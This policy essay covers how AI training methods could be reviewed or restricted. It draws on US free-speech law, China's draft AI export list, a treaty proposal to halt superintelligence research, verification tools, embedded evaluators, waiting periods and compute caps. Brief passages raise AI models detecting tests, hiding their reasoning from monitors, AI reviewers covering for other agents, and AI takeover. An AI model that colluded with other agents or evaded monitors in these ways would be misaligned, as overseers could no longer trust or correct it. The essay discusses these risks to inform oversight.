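The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and American judges presume that a prior restraint, which blocks speech before it is published, is unlawful. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost in the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher take their standard from that case, which is that the government must show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

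A paper on a training method would rarely meet the legal standard for blocking publication. Somebody has to read the paper, gather data and chips, train a model and then misuse it, and each step takes time and can fail. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that there had been no demonstration of AI destruction to put before a court. The break-ins by AI models during tests in 2026 give the government better evidence that models can do harm, but they don't show that a particular paper would. Judge Warren accepted a long chain of steps between an article and a bomb, but the bomb's effects were well known, and his decision is an exception.

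A training run is much easier to regulate because it is mainly conduct. A law could require a licence for runs that exceed a certain size or use a particular method, and still let everyone discuss that method. Mark and Scher compare AI software with plans for a skyscraper. Architects and engineers use the plans to exchange ideas, but the government can still regulate the building's structure.

Code falls between the two because people read it and machines run it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider how the code functions. Mark and Scher list several later cases in which courts allowed restrictions on software because of what it does. One court upheld charges against an engineer for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, and others accepted limits on files for making untraceable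 guns.

Applying this to AI, Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which researchers write for each other to read and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody can read as an argument. The *Bernstein* panel limited its ruling to source code and left open whether object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, is protected. Mark and Scher support their conclusion by saying that the panel denied object code protection, so their distinction, though still sensible, has less support in the case than they suggest.

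If they are right, American law protects training methods better than trained models. A regulator would have a reasonable case for forbidding the release of a dangerous model, but a very weak one for forbidding a paper that explains how to train it.

A licensing system for models can also count as a prior restraint, but courts sometimes accept administrative restraints of this kind. According to Mark and Scher, such a system needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The encryption rules lacked most of these. Clear standards would be especially hard to write for a system that licenses methods, because nobody can yet say in advance which features of a method make the resulting models dangerous.

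Mark and Scher also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid an aid group from teaching designated terrorist organisations how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government didn't have to show that an attack was near. Mark and Scher argue that future harms from AI could therefore justify some limits on speech. But the case concerned direct help to named groups, which the Court distinguished from independent advocacy. The ruling would support a ban on teaching reinforcement learning to a terrorist group more readily than a ban on a conference paper.

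Even a lawful system would need new legislation from Congress, because courts don't let agencies claim sweeping new powers from old statutes. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI.

Requiring a confidential notice is easier to defend than forbidding publication, but it still carries legal risk. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and lawyers interviewed by the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, discuss whether a developer's design choices might count as protected expression. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Lawfare notes that courts have sometimes protected trade secrets on this ground, though the law is unpredictable. A regulator that kept the filings secret would be at much less legal risk than one that published them.

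### China's draft list

China has gone further than the United States in listing AI know-how. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of far more, according to CSET, which translated the 2025 version. China had already used it for algorithms in 2020, when it added technology for personalised recommendations. That gave the government a say in any sale of TikTok.

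Across all fields, the draft would prohibit 14 technologies and restrict 26. The AI entries include:

- software that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code (prohibited);
- models that developers trained on "core" national data and then offered as a service (prohibited);
- high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work (prohibited);
- AI that helps find software vulnerabilities (restricted);
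- the core technology of the largest or most capable models (restricted).

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the last entry would restrict a model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The agent entries are closer to a list of techniques, including, for example, planning technology that can divide a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with at least 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of the steps.

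With these thresholds, the draft is only partly a rule about methods, because it restricts large-model technology based on the model that the technology produced. A new kind of reinforcement learning that a team had tried only on a model with 7 billion weights would probably meet none of the three conditions, even if it later became important. The agent entries also depend on measured performance, so someone has to build and test an agent before they can apply.

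The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. 荣's example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, below the size limit. It ranks in the top ten, but DeepSeek has already published the weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the size limit and can't use the exemption because it is closed.

While the revised catalogue is still a draft, an announcement by China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. The requirement runs from the day the announcement appeared until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must report who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what expected price. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but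 were not complete when the announcement appeared.

The rule on foreign control is probably partly a response to the case of Manus, an AI agent company. According to 荣, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal. An export rule that covered only files would not have applied, because the know-how left with the company.

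Under the draft, installing a restricted model on computers abroad is an export of technology, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. Selling access to a model through an app or a programming interface is not. Developers releasing technology as open source would get automatic licences. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by 玉渊谭天, a commentary outlet linked to Chinese state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had each registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement.

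If that report is right, registration delayed them very little. Through registration, the ministry learns what is leaving the country, but none of the required information amounts to a safety test. The ministry's spokesperson gave misuse by hostile groups as one reason for the controls, and the ban on exporting malware generators fits that aim. Other entries, such as chip design and fast connections between chips, seem meant more to protect an industry. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who say the catalogue should prevent the outflow of core technologies.

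### What the United States controls instead

American export rules for AI concentrate on chips. The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, should stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the chip restrictions, according to the Commerce Department bureau that issued it (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, and also covers related software and technology. None of these provisions lists a method of training a general-purpose model.

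The US government has sometimes controlled models. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. In June 2026 the administration put export controls on two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). An official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Export law can stop a commercial model within days, even for customers in the US. It worked that fast because one company ran the models on computers it controlled, whereas no one company controls the computers on which a published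 method can be used.

The United States has one small precedent for controlling a training method. In January 2020 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for software specially designed to train neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data. The rule was temporary and very narrow. It defined the software by a specific purpose, which a general method for improving reasoning doesn't have.

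### What the law leaves open

| Form of review | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before publication | Unlawful except perhaps in an extreme case | Needs a new law and a strong justification | Legally possible, but current policy favours open release |
| Approval before a large training run | Probably lawful with a new act of Congress | Probably lawful with a new law | Ethics committees already approve some projects |
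| Licence before an unpublished method goes abroad | Possible under existing export law | Possible under existing export law | In the draft, for listed technology |
| Confidential notice to a regulator | Probably lawful if the filing stays secret | Close to existing documentation duties | In force for listed exports |

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and scientific research but allows limits that are necessary and proportionate. European human rights law permits some prior restraints, though judges examine them very carefully. The AI Act mostly exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, so lawmakers would have to amend it for the Commission to approve training methods in advance.

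In 2012 the Dutch government insisted that, under European export law, Ron Fouchier's team needed a licence to publish its bird flu research in an American journal. The team applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that decision aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether publishing a manuscript can require an export licence.

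China's government has the most legal freedom to restrict a training method. It could combine its export list with the ethics rules that Geopolitechs translated, which require applicants to describe a project's algorithm before work starts. For now, the ethics committees don't look for dangerous gains in capability, and the export officials look only at what leaves the country.

Export controls in all three places restrict only who may receive a method, so a company that invents a dangerous one can still use it at home. In the United States, the easiest way to close that gap would be to require a licence for the training run, with a confidential description of the method. The proposed treaty on superintelligence, which cites nuclear secrecy as a precedent, would go further and restrict the research itself. American courts would probably accept such a restriction only with far better evidence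 that a training method is dangerous than anyone has today.

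## How would review of training methods work in practice?

Nobody runs a full review of training methods yet. The most detailed plan is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which goes much further than safety review because it aims to stop all progress towards superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to a much lighter arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators could in principle see a new method before any model uses it.

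### A treaty to stop progress

A safety reviewer normally lets work continue once the risks look acceptable. Scher and colleagues instead want a treaty under which governments would keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, potentially for decades, because they think nobody knows how to make it safe. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce it, so the treaty treats general progress as the hazard. It could forbid a method that only made training much cheaper, even if every model trained that way had been harmless.

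They give three reasons why limits on computing power aren't enough. First, they assume that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so the limits would have to keep falling until even ordinary home computers became dangerous. Second, some methods bring sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need far less computing power than today's networks.

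Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capability or dramatically cut the computing it needs;
- methods for training at scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the computing limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. The draft sets no numerical thresholds for "significantly" or "dramatically", so officials would face the same problem as biologists who have to decide what counts as a "non-trivial likelihood".

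These officials would work in the Research Controls division of the treaty's technical body. They would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if they let the division monitor it. Nobody could do prohibited work, and countries couldn't fund, teach, host or publish it either. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundaries of these categories and revise those boundaries as the field changed.

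In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change which training methods are banned. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. Every council member would have a veto, and the only members at first would be the United States and China, so either country could end a new ban after 30 days.

Article IX deals with enforcement. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules and punishes violations. National law would set the penalties, but they must be strong enough to deter people. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that countries might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Researchers who made a forbidden discovery by accident could report it through a secure channel.

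American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in related areas. A researcher's home country could supervise the interview. The officials would also track where these people work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a friendlier precedent. It gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

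The number of people to interview looks manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 twice a year, for two hours each time, would take 20,000 hours, or about a dozen full-time interviewers. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences at the same rate would take about 165 interviewers. Finding people who have gone into hiding would be much harder.

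Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, and lists the Scher treaty as one possible deal.

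How strict method review should be depends largely on whether careful work and moderate caution are enough to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei as believing that they are. If so, a reviewer who catches mistakes is very useful. But if nobody knows how to make the end product safe, approving methods one at a time only makes development more orderly, without making that product safe.

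### How inspectors would check

In June 2026 Aaron Scher followed up the treaty with *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying research limits. Eight target secret projects, 12 target organisations that have declared themselves, five target monitored chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous knowledge and models from spreading. Five of the 28 would be especially useful for reviewing methods.

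| Mechanism | What inspectors would examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Research plans, before work starts | Nobody can predict well what research will lead to |
| Pre-publication review | Results, before others read them | Many computer scientists work in public from the start |
| Automated code review | All code, through an AI system that flags new training algorithms | Inspectors must know that it runs every time and that nobody can trick it |
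| Resident auditors | Daily work inside the organisation | Organisations would accept record-keeping more readily |
| Checks on large training runs | Training code, for methods nobody has declared | They only work on monitored chips |

Pre-registration would mostly prevent accidents. It would also remove an excuse, because anyone later found doing forbidden work must have either avoided registering or received a wrong answer from the authorities. Scher thinks software could do most of the screening, which would make the process much faster than review by the ethics boards and drug regulators that assess research plans today.

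Automated code review could protect trade secrets, since the reviewing system could report only that a file contains a new training algorithm. It might also catch faults that don't appear in any research plan, such as the software error that exposed Claude's reasoning to the reward function. Resident auditors are the oldest of the five ideas. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

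Checking large runs is probably the best of the five for training methods. Someone who had developed a forbidden method on a small hidden cluster would eventually want to use it at scale, and the big clusters would all be under inspection. An inspector would only have to notice that the method was new, not predict what it could do. Under the treaty, any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing.

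Scher has serious doubts about the rest of the system. Researchers can develop many methods on eight chips or fewer, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. To detect secret projects, the paper relies most on ordinary intelligence work and whistleblowers. It suggests paying whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

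Making the research illegal would also discourage most people from trying. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold saving in computing that used to take one year would take about ten years at 10% of the effort. The treaty could stay effective for quite a while at that pace, but a single hidden team with a very good idea would make it fail.

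The same tools could do a lot of harm. Scher's catalogue includes employee-monitoring software, sting operations and lie detectors, and Scher warns that governments could use such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even honest inspectors could leak secrets or shut down harmless work. Whistleblower schemes carry little of this risk, but many of the other measures would need safeguards, which Scher leaves for later work.

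### Boards, notices and embedded evaluators

A company could start reviewing its own training methods now, without any new law. It could give a veto over them to an internal board like the one Wasil and colleagues suggested for publications. The board could read the code, question the inventors and see results that no regulator would get. But its members would work for the company, so a chief executive who wanted a new method badly enough could overrule them, replace them or rewrite their mandate.

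Notifying a regulator as well would make it harder for the company to suppress a warning. But the regulator couldn't stop anything, and it would have to trust that the company's description of the method was complete.

An evaluator embedded in the company could check its training methods. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR nearly the same access as an employee. Six people received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and publish their conclusions.

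The arrangement formally covers training methods. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that led to it, committed Anthropic to letting evaluators assess the alignment of "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". An evaluator could therefore ask about a new kind of reinforcement learning while it was still an experiment. But the commitment doesn't give evaluators the power to approve or refuse a method, and it doesn't promise that anyone will tell them when a new one appears.

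METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how publishing such a review would go. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A report on a promising training method would consist almost entirely of such evidence. Readers would learn whether METR was worried but would have to take its word for why. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers would know what kind of evidence was missing.

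Before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from an audit. This is a fair objection to treating METR as a regulator. It matters less if the evaluators' job is to notice new methods and warn others, because that job mainly requires access and technical skill.

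In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. It isn't clear that any of the scopes covers methods that no model has used yet.

### One invented method under two regimes

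Imagine that a team at a company in San Francisco invents "self-set practice", in which a model writes its own coding problems, writes programs to check the answers, and trains on both. In trials, the team found a compute-equivalent gain of 2 with 10^19 FLOP of training, 3 with 10^20 and 4.5 with 10^21. The company wants to use 10^24 FLOP to train its best existing model this way.

The light regime combines an internal board, a notice to a regulator and embedded evaluators. The deadlines here are as invented as the method.

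1. On day 1 the team sends the board a description, the test results and the planned settings. The company sends a shorter confidential notice to the regulator.
2. By day 7 the evaluators have compared the reported results with the experiment logs. The gain has grown by half with each tenfold increase in computing, so they project about 15 for the large run (4.5 × 1.5^3). If growth slowed to 20% per step, it would be about 8.
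3. By day 14 the board decides. It allows the run on condition that the team stops a quarter of the way through for hacking tests, and checks that people can still read the model's reasoning.
4. The regulator decides nothing. It passes the description to a government testing body, which starts writing harder hacking tests, since the method rewards skill at code.
5. The run starts on day 15. If the quarter-way tests go badly, the board can stop it.

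The company has lost two weeks at most, and it would probably have spent some of that time preparing the run anyway. The decision is based on real data and comes before the dangerous model exists. But the company's own employees make it, and the company expects to earn a lot of money from the result. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that companies that comply with AI legislation should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If that became law, a favourable decision would not be a defence in court.

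Under the treaty, the team would need an answer before it ran even the small tests. Self-set practice is a way to train general-purpose models better, so the Research Controls division would probably put it in the first category of Article VIII. The division would have to decide from a description, without test results, because running the tests might itself be a crime. If it classified the method as prohibited, the team could not run the tests.

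Suppose the division called it controlled instead. The team could run its small tests under monitoring, since training below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval as such. The planned run would still be illegal, however safe the method was, because the treaty caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. (DeepSeek's reinforcement learning would have broken this cap too. A fifth of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that went into its base model is 6 × 10^23.)

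The team could shrink the run to 5 × 10^22 FLOP. It would then have to report the run in advance and give inspectors access to all of its training code and data. The inspectors couldn't let the run begin, because self-set practice wouldn't be on the list of approved techniques. The technical body would first have to add the method to the list, and either the United States or China could veto that. A refusal could come within a day, but the draft sets no deadline for the decision, so the team might never get approval.

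This is a bad way to review a method's safety, because the most important decision comes when the least is known. It makes more sense for people who want to stop progress, because they think wrongly banning a harmless method does little harm compared with allowing a dangerous one. A government that wanted safety review without a halt would do better to adopt the treaty's check on large training runs and leave out most of Article VIII.

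### When AI systems devise the methods

Both regimes assume that a person comes up with an idea and knows it is new. AI systems do a growing share of the work at the leading companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that models write 80% of the company's code.

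Progress doesn't increase eightfold just because the amount of code does. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. In August, Anthropic had said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. However, Tadepalli attributes much of the speed-up to extra computing.

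METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes critics who think Anthropic exaggerates, as well as doubts about its call for a slowdown, which one critic, Giansiracusa, considers "literally impossible".

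Even today's level of automation makes it hard to review methods one by one. If a group of AI agents tried 1,000 variations on a training recipe each week, a screen that wrongly flagged 5% would send about 2,600 harmless ones a year to human reviewers. As with papers, a company would have to review only what it chose to scale up, or have another AI system do the reviewing. If it used an AI reviewer, it would need good reasons to believe that the system was competent and wasn't covering for the agents.

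It is also less clear whom to ask when an AI agent develops the training method. DeepSeek's four central researchers could have explained their ideas to a reviewer in an afternoon, but an agent's human supervisor may know only that the new recipe scored better than the old one. On the other hand, the agent works on its company's computers, where every prompt, program and result can leave a record. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Monitoring will become less informative if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

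This is a bigger problem for the treaty. Interviews, employment records and whistleblowers can expose a hidden project because AI research has needed a few thousand skilled people, but Scher expects that once models are good enough at research, such a project will need only computing power. The paper therefore considers stopping anyone from building such models. Governments might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research skill. These would be rules about data and finished models, so a treaty that began by restricting methods would end up relying on model review, even though nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

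When Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty, they wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence just by running. They warned that once models could, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. METR's findings suggest that models have come much closer to that point in little more than a year, so the draft already needs stronger controls on use.

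### Waiting before a new model does research

Anthropic has adopted one such control. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei wants the law to require such a wait, but recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the difference between the two periods to pressure on companies from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

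The two-week delay is meant to give evaluators time to test a new model before it can change how the company trains the next one. METR could also check that Anthropic observes the delay, because the September commitment calls for embedded evaluators to verify that the company follows its safety commitments.

Reviewers would need to decide what counts as capabilities research. If a new model fixes a bug in the training software, designs a better hacking test or makes experiments cheaper to run, the next model may benefit even if nobody intended that. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* faces the same difficulty with its preferred policy, a legal limit on the risk a company may create. To enforce the limit, auditors would have to determine which interactions use AI to automate AI research.

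The wait also sets the company's research back by less than its full length, because work continues with the old model. Suppose the old model makes research 2 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one would make it 2.2 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided work instead of 132. Once it starts using the new model, it can make up the missing 12 days' worth in about five and a half days.

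*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in a much fuller model of AI progress made by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped pacing might gain a year or two. These figures depend on a forecast of how AI research will speed up, which nobody can check yet, but the reason for the small effect doesn't depend on its details.

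Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, reaches a similarly poor opinion with a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability, six 14-day waits total only 84 days. Gould and Bostock's result is even lower.

Evaluators could use the two-week delay to test how good the new model is at inventing training methods and whether it reports its results honestly. The hypothetical board needed the same amount of time to examine one method with three sets of test results. But Anthropic's commitment covers only when the model may start this research. It doesn't require a review of the methods the model devises from day 15 onwards, so the company would have to add one, most sensibly when it decides to use such a method in a large training run.

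## Are computing power, developers or finished models better targets?

Regulators can count computing power, test finished models and watch a handful of large companies without predicting what a new algorithm will do. But rules based on any of these can miss new methods, so the use of a new method is probably most helpful as a signal to test a model earlier or more thoroughly. Lawmakers faced a similar choice over genetically modified crops, and the results go back more than thirty years.

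### What happened with crops

A regulator can decide which new crops need a safety review by looking at the plant itself (the product) or at how the breeder made it (the process). The United States officially chose the product. Under a 1986 White House policy, the agencies that already regulated food, pesticides and plant pests also took on engineered plants, on the principle that genetic engineering isn't dangerous in itself.

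In practice, the Department of Agriculture's test depended heavily on the process used to engineer a plant. The department reviewed a plant if the developer had used DNA from a plant pest, or had used a pest such as *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that can carry genes into plants. In 2011 it decided that its rules didn't cover a herbicide-tolerant bluegrass from the lawn-care company Scotts, because Scotts had inserted the genes with a gene gun and used no pest DNA. The same trait would have needed review if Scotts had used the bacterium. A 2020 rule gave more weight to traits, but a federal judge in California threw it out in December 2024, which brought back the old test.

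Canada comes much closer to a pure product rule. It reviews plants whose traits are new to the country and could affect safety, whatever method the breeder used. Wheat made herbicide-tolerant with mutation-causing chemicals therefore goes through the same review as genetically engineered wheat. This rule catches crops that the other two systems miss. But even breeders who only cross plants must work out whether a trait counts as novel, and they have long complained that the answer is hard to predict.

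The European Union regulates genetically modified organisms according to how they are made. Its 2001 directive covers organisms with genes altered in ways that don't occur naturally, but exempts mutagenesis, in which breeders cause random mutations with radiation or chemicals and keep the useful plants. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, objected that this exemption let herbicide-tolerant crops escape review. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covers only techniques with a long safety record. Newer, more precise techniques such as CRISPR gene editing therefore came under the full rules, while the older random ones stayed exempt.

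The EU rule was thus both too broad and too narrow. A breeder who changed a single DNA letter with CRISPR faced a long and expensive assessment, but a breeder who used radiation to get the same trait, along with many unknown mutations, did not. Inspectors often couldn't enforce this distinction, because a small edit can look exactly like a natural mutation.

In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to exempt plants made with new genomic techniques from most GMO rules if conventional breeding could also have produced them. The Commission had proposed to define this group partly by a limit of 20 genetic changes. Other plants made with these techniques stay under the old rules, as do any that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide. The breeder's method still brings a plant into the system, but how much scrutiny it gets depends on its features.

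The case for reviewing only the product is stronger for crops than for AI. Two plants with the same DNA are the same, whichever method the breeder used. Some AI methods, such as FlashAttention, also leave the product unchanged because they only do the same calculation faster. But nobody can read a model's weights as a breeder reads a DNA sequence, and recent models often detect tests. A reviewer therefore learns more from how a developer trained a model than from how a breeder made a plant.

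### Capping the computing that goes into research

Rules that count the computing power used in a single training run have become less reliable. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers largely assumed bigger pretraining runs would produce more capable AI. OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company was short of time and put its effort into post-training a smaller model.

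Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after o1 came out, argues that a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies as computing gets cheaper, but that raising it would exempt efficient models. A developer could also split a training run among three or four data centres to stay below a reporting threshold that applies to each centre separately.

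A newer idea is to limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a cap of 15% from January 2027. It would work like this:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the person responsible, and the code and data.
2. An AI system and human staff sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else.
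3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In their illustration, capabilities research uses 66% of a company's computing power before the cap. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They think this is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

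In Tadepalli's model of Anthropic's research, progress is proportional to research compute to the power of 0.45. Cutting research's share of computing from 66% to 15% would reduce research compute by a factor of 4.4, so progress would slow by a factor of roughly 4.4^0.45, or about 2. It might slow more, because the cap also covers the AI agents that do research, which the model treats as labour. But because the cap is a share of total computing, it allows more research compute as a company buys more chips. If the company's total computing doubled every year, 15% would equal the old research budget after a little over two years.

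Larsen and Dean count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, preparing data, training more capable models, and using AI inside the company for any of these. They admit that they can't define the category precisely and that there are many edge cases. Training on human feedback, which made chatbots both better behaved and much more useful, would count as capabilities research, so safety researchers with a similar idea would have to compete for part of the 15%.

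In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, where both work, had suggested a way around this problem. Companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and, for example, 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors wouldn't have to judge whether the safety research was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from it. The company would therefore have little reason to develop a valuable new method there. If it found one by accident, though, the method would spread immediately.

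The best objection to any of these caps is that companies could cheat. Larsen and Dean acknowledge on their website that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% could be using 21%. They worry especially about computing power that a company uses elsewhere and research that it reports in the wrong category.

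Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues in effect that regulators can't avoid this work. A company could get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden part on unmonitored chips, so regulators need a verified account of all its computing anyway.

A cap would not stop discoveries that take little computing power. Half of the innovations Barnett examined were of this kind, and a company with limited computing power for research would have even more reason to look for them. The records could still help someone reviewing training methods, because an auditor who reads code to classify a job may well see a new training algorithm months before any large model uses it.

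### A shared limit on pretraining loss

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, for "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading chains of thought. Pachocki expects surprising new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

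A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on operations because it covers new pretraining methods without anyone having to identify or understand them. A better pretraining algorithm lowers the loss without using more computing power. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers loss a much better guide than computing power alone for this reason.

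Losses are hard to compare across companies, but the problem is probably solvable. Companies usually report the average loss per token, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 900 on the same passage. A model that splits it into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.9, while one that splits it into 1,300 has an average of 0.69, which falls inside Pachocki's window although the model predicts the passage no better. Ivanov corrected for this when comparing open-weight models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

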